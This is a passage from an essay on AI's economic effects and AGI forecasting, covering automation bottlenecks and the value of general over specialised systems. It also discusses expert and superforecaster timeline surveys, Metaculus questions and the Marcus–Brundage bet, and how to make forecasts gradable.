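Evidence on companies' results is thinner. The World Economic Forum article cites an MIT study of 300 public AI deployments in which only about one pilot in 20 produced rapid revenue gains. Critics contest the exact figure, and a pilot that cuts costs could raise profits without raising revenue. The study attributes the low success rate more to poor fit with how companies work than to weak models. The consulting firm Gartner expects companies to scrap over 40% of their AI agent projects by 2027, partly because of rising costs and unclear value.

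These results are compatible with strong bottlenecks, but also with slow adoption. Researchers could distinguish the two by studying companies that have already automated most of a process. If output there stopped rising while people waited for one remaining step, such as legal approval, that would be good evidence of a bottleneck.

### Where generality begins to matter

Specialised systems could greatly change the economy without general AI. If they took over the tasks that now fill 80% of labour time, and workers could move to the remaining tasks, output could rise fivefold even if all the tasks had to be done in fixed proportions. It could rise much further if firms found substitutes for the work that still needed people. If the systems left people only supplementary work, the need for human labour might not limit growth at all.

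Generality becomes more valuable when the work keeps changing. Suppose that each year 5% of labour time shifts to tasks that nobody has done before, and that building a specialist for a new task takes two years. At any moment, about 10% of the work has no specialist. If production needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output can be at most 10 times what it would be without automation, even if machines do everything else for free. If a system can learn a new task in a month, the share of work that machines can't do falls to about 0.4%, and the limit rises to 240 times. The limit is the same whether one general system learns the task or a development service builds a specialist for it, as long as both are equally fast.

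Breadth is similarly valuable for coordination. In stable work such as processing standard invoices, a fixed sequence of specialists works well, and Teo's test showed no benefit from a supervisor. When a project changes along the way, a person or system has to understand what each specialist's result means for the others. People can do this for now, so narrow systems can spread without a general AI to oversee them, but people's time then becomes the next bottleneck.

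Specialised systems are least suited to the last tasks, which are also the most valuable to automate. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, automating the first half of all labour time doubles the maximum output, and so does going from 98% to 99%. By then, the remaining tasks will probably be rare and varied, like the clerk's foreign disputes, so a system specialised for one of them would have few uses over which to recover its cost. The more work specialised systems take over, the more an employer should be willing to pay for a person or machine that can handle the rest.

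## How forecasts change with the milestone they predict

Machines may be able to do most paid work long before they can do all of it, so forecasts of "most" and "all" can be decades apart. People who forecast "human-level AI" often don't say which they mean. Even experts answering a precise question give very different dates when the wording changes.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

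*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. The 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted, had all published at one of six leading AI conferences or journals in the previous year.

The survey had two questions about when machines would outperform people at everything:

- **Tasks.** 1,714 respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
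- **Occupations.** 774 respondents forecast "full automation of labor", which exists when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation counts when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

For both questions, respondents were told to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

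Each respondent gave three year-probability pairs. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. This doesn't mean that half the respondents expected the milestones by those years, although the years are often quoted as medians.

The forecasts place the automation of all occupations after the automation of all tasks. It should come no later, because occupations are made up largely of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The earlier rounds had the same problem. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a 2016 forecast of 122 years for occupations.

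| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

### Possible reasons for the gap

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the tasks question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people who answered the other question may have allowed for wars and other disasters. That allowance can't explain much of the gap. The tasks group gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so its figure for 2037 would be in between, perhaps 30%. The occupations group gave 10% by 2037. To account for that difference, disasters within 14 years would have to prevent two-thirds of the cases in which AI would otherwise have reached the milestone.

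Two other survey results are evidence against another possible explanation, that respondents pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Researchers expected machines to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, which is before 2047. When the occupations group named jobs they expected to be among the last automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, followed by science, and few of these jobs involve much physical work.

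The order of the questions is a more convincing explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last. They had just thought of a hard case, while someone asked about "every task" may not think of any particular task.

Some respondents may also have forecast when occupations would disappear, even though they were told to ignore adoption. The word "occupation" brings to mind employers, licences and customers, and radiologists still have jobs even though software can now do part of their work. Researchers could separate these last two explanations by dropping the preliminary questions for one group and asking another to list some difficult tasks before forecasting a date for "every task".

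The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who gave the year when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The headline date of 2047 combines both sets of answers, so it is much less precise than it looks.

### What forecasters predicted in 2026

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

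1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
2. Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The panel forecast when most panel members would agree that such a system existed, rather than directly forecasting when one would exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this agreement before 2100 and, if it did happen by then, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

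The expert date is earlier than it would otherwise be because the question assumed that the milestone would be reached ("if it did"). Given an 80% chance that it is ever reached, the overall chance is 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This figure is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

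In November, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast a different milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect it in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define it roughly as the point when a company would rather have only automated AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

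| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 |
| Institute's superforecasters | The same | 2028 |
| Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | AI replaces the best AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
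| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Much of the variation in forecasts comes from differences in the milestone they predict. The same experts expect AI to be able to do a day's programming twenty years before it can do nearly all desk work. AI research is a single occupation, so a forecast of 2027 for AI that can do AI research and a forecast of 2050 for AI that can do all non-physical occupations could both be right.

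But the last row shows a real disagreement. Lifland and colleagues say AI at that level could automate all white-collar work, which is at least as demanding as the institute's definition. They give about even odds that such AI arrives before 2028, while the experts gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. Waiting for a product, a lower price and the panel's agreement might add a few years to the earlier forecast, but not decades.

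The institute's dates are probably too late. In the April survey, experts expected the longest software task that AI could do with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, experts had also underestimated it, and AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to move the institute's dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much, because doing well on benchmarks is much easier than covering every occupation.

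The AI Futures Project's dates depend heavily on one estimate. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November. They don't yet know why the model was wrong. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and most of these extrapolations don't allow for further acceleration.

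Even a well-defined milestone can be hard to connect to a measurement. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, an "automated coder" arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project first forecast this milestone by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what task length would be enough for an automated coder, or whether any finite length would be. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

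### How automating AI research could speed up other work

Automating AI research could bring other milestones forward because AI researchers produce the systems that automate other work. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* describes a sequence from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher and then to more capable systems, with each helping to develop the next. The sequence relies mainly on better software, which developers can use almost immediately, whereas new chips take a long time to manufacture.

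Forecasters estimate how long a step will take by dividing the time people would need without the new AI by the expected speed-up. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* gives the scenario's estimate for the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher as 3.4 years of human-only software work. The step would take two years if AI made progress 1.7 times as fast, or about eight months at five times the speed. The speed-up should also grow during the step as the AI improves.

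The objection in the title is that the parts of research AI hasn't sped up limit the total gain. Amdahl's law is the computing version of the bottleneck calculation for a firm writing reports. Suppose 40% of research time goes on waiting for computer experiments to finish. Even if everything else took no time, progress would be only 2.5 times as fast (1 / 0.4), and the 3.4 years would shrink to 16 months. To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, AI would have to make the other 60% of the work about 3.2 times as fast.

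But AI with good judgement could reduce the waiting as well as the work around it, because a better researcher chooses more informative experiments and needs fewer of them. The evidence from current agents is mixed. METR's estimate suggests that they already speed up a leading company, but when agents had to invent a training method themselves, they produced only 15% of the improvement that human researchers did.

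The next step, from AI research to other occupations, is less certain. AI research takes place on computers, and many of its results are easy to measure. Other fields have delays that no amount of AI research can remove. The Swedish mammography trial had to wait for cancers to appear between screenings, and a protein that binds its target still has to be tested for safety in patients. Better AI might still help by designing trials that need fewer patients.

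Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes seriously the possibility of AI improving itself, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. This could be true even if there were a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because companies would still have to build products, test them, persuade customers and satisfy regulators. AI could help with some of these steps, but institutions such as hospitals and courts change their rules more slowly than models improve.

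Experts disagree about how quickly the effects would spread. Some people expect automated AI research to transform the economy and others doubt it, so METR (2025) ran a pilot survey on the question with the Forecasting Research Institute, covering 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. In the larger survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence and an 80% chance within thirty years.

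### Turning general AI into a list of tasks

Prediction platforms need questions that someone can eventually settle, so they replace "general AI" with a list of tests. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) requires a single system that can pass four tests. In October 2025, the forecasters' combined estimate was October 2027.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports researcher Ethan Mollick's claim that AI had already passed three of the four tests, leaving only a classic Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing a weak Turing test, GPT-3 with passing a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, and GPT-4 with passing the SAT, an American college entrance exam. But the question requires one system to pass every test, and these are three different models. A newer model might pass all three, but someone would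 have to check, since newer models can be worse at some tasks, such as chess.

Metaculus also has a harder question, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. It requires general robotic abilities and a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine. In March 2026 the estimate was September 2032, about five years later than for the weaker question. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a system unable to develop new abilities for itself could still meet the criteria. In April 2026 this play-money market gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the Metaculus question won't really be general. The concern is reasonable, but the 76% figure means little because very few people had traded in the market.

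Developers can train for the tasks on a published list. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and a developer trains a system on the ten on the list. The system could get a perfect score while being able to do only 1% of the tasks. If testers instead drew ten tasks at random after the developer had finished, that system would almost certainly fail. With a pass mark of eight, a system that could do half the tasks would pass about 5% of the time, and one that could do 90% of them would pass about 93% of the time. A random draw is much better evidence of generality, but forecasters dislike it because they can't tell in advance which tasks they are making predictions about.

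The bet between the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage tries to prevent this kind of narrow success. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks:

- Four are tasks for ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning a new video game.
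- Two are for experts: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- Four are for the most capable people: writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-quality discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. If it can do at least eight of the tasks in their bet, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage would need a 91% chance of winning to break even, but forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance in January 2025.

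Ten separate systems don't count toward the bet, but developers can spend about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's time adapting a system to each task. Eight tasks could therefore take $8 million and 80 weeks of skilled work. That is cheap for a scientific breakthrough but far too much for a $200 freelance project, so winning the bet wouldn't show that AI could do ordinary work at a reasonable price. The judges can also decide how general the successful systems are.

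The list can also rule out a system that might be general AI by the human-range definition and able to do most office jobs. A system that matched ordinary adults and experts on every task would complete only six of the ten, too few to win.

On 2 September 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero". That count is now hard to defend. Within days, as AGI Society describes, GPT-6 Astra had formalised and verified OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the kind of work in the tenth task. The bet's clarified standard is stricter and requires success on each of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are also close to the video game task. The judges would have to decide whether solving Navier–Stokes counts as a Nobel-quality discovery.

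### Separate forecasts for ability, cost and use

Forecasts about particular tasks are much easier to grade. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks that forecast as false. It rates Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human as "mostly false", but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate. In September 2026, less than a year after McLau's deadline, OpenAI published its model's computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected such a result to take 27 years.

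By contrast, the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the report normally grades its predictions each year. It rated two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But it can't grade the AGI prediction unless someone defines AGI, perhaps after seeing what happened.

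A useful forecast names a task, an acceptance standard, a cost and a degree of use, with a separate probability for each stage. Musk's latest prediction has none of these. In August 2026 he wrote that AI "will be able to do anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. No test could cover "anything", but the prediction implies success at each particular digital task, so one can choose a task and make the prediction precise. Here is a version for bathroom design:

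| Part | A forecast for 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|
| Task | From a client's brief and measurements, an AI agent on public sale produces a floor plan, a matching 3D model and realistic pictures of a new bathroom |
| Acceptance standard | On 100 unpublished projects, most of a panel of three designers rates the AI's work above that of an experienced professional at least 90 times |
| Cost | Computing, failed attempts and human checking together average less than $100 per accepted design |
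| Degree of use | At least a quarter of clients who buy such designs online choose a service with no human designer |

A forecaster might give a 50% chance that an agent will meet the standard, a 60% chance that it will meet the cost limit if it meets the standard, and a 10% chance of the stated use if it meets both. The overall chances are then 50% for ability, 30% for affordable ability and 3% for widespread use. Someone who asked this forecaster whether AI would "do bathroom design" by 2028 could get any of the three numbers.
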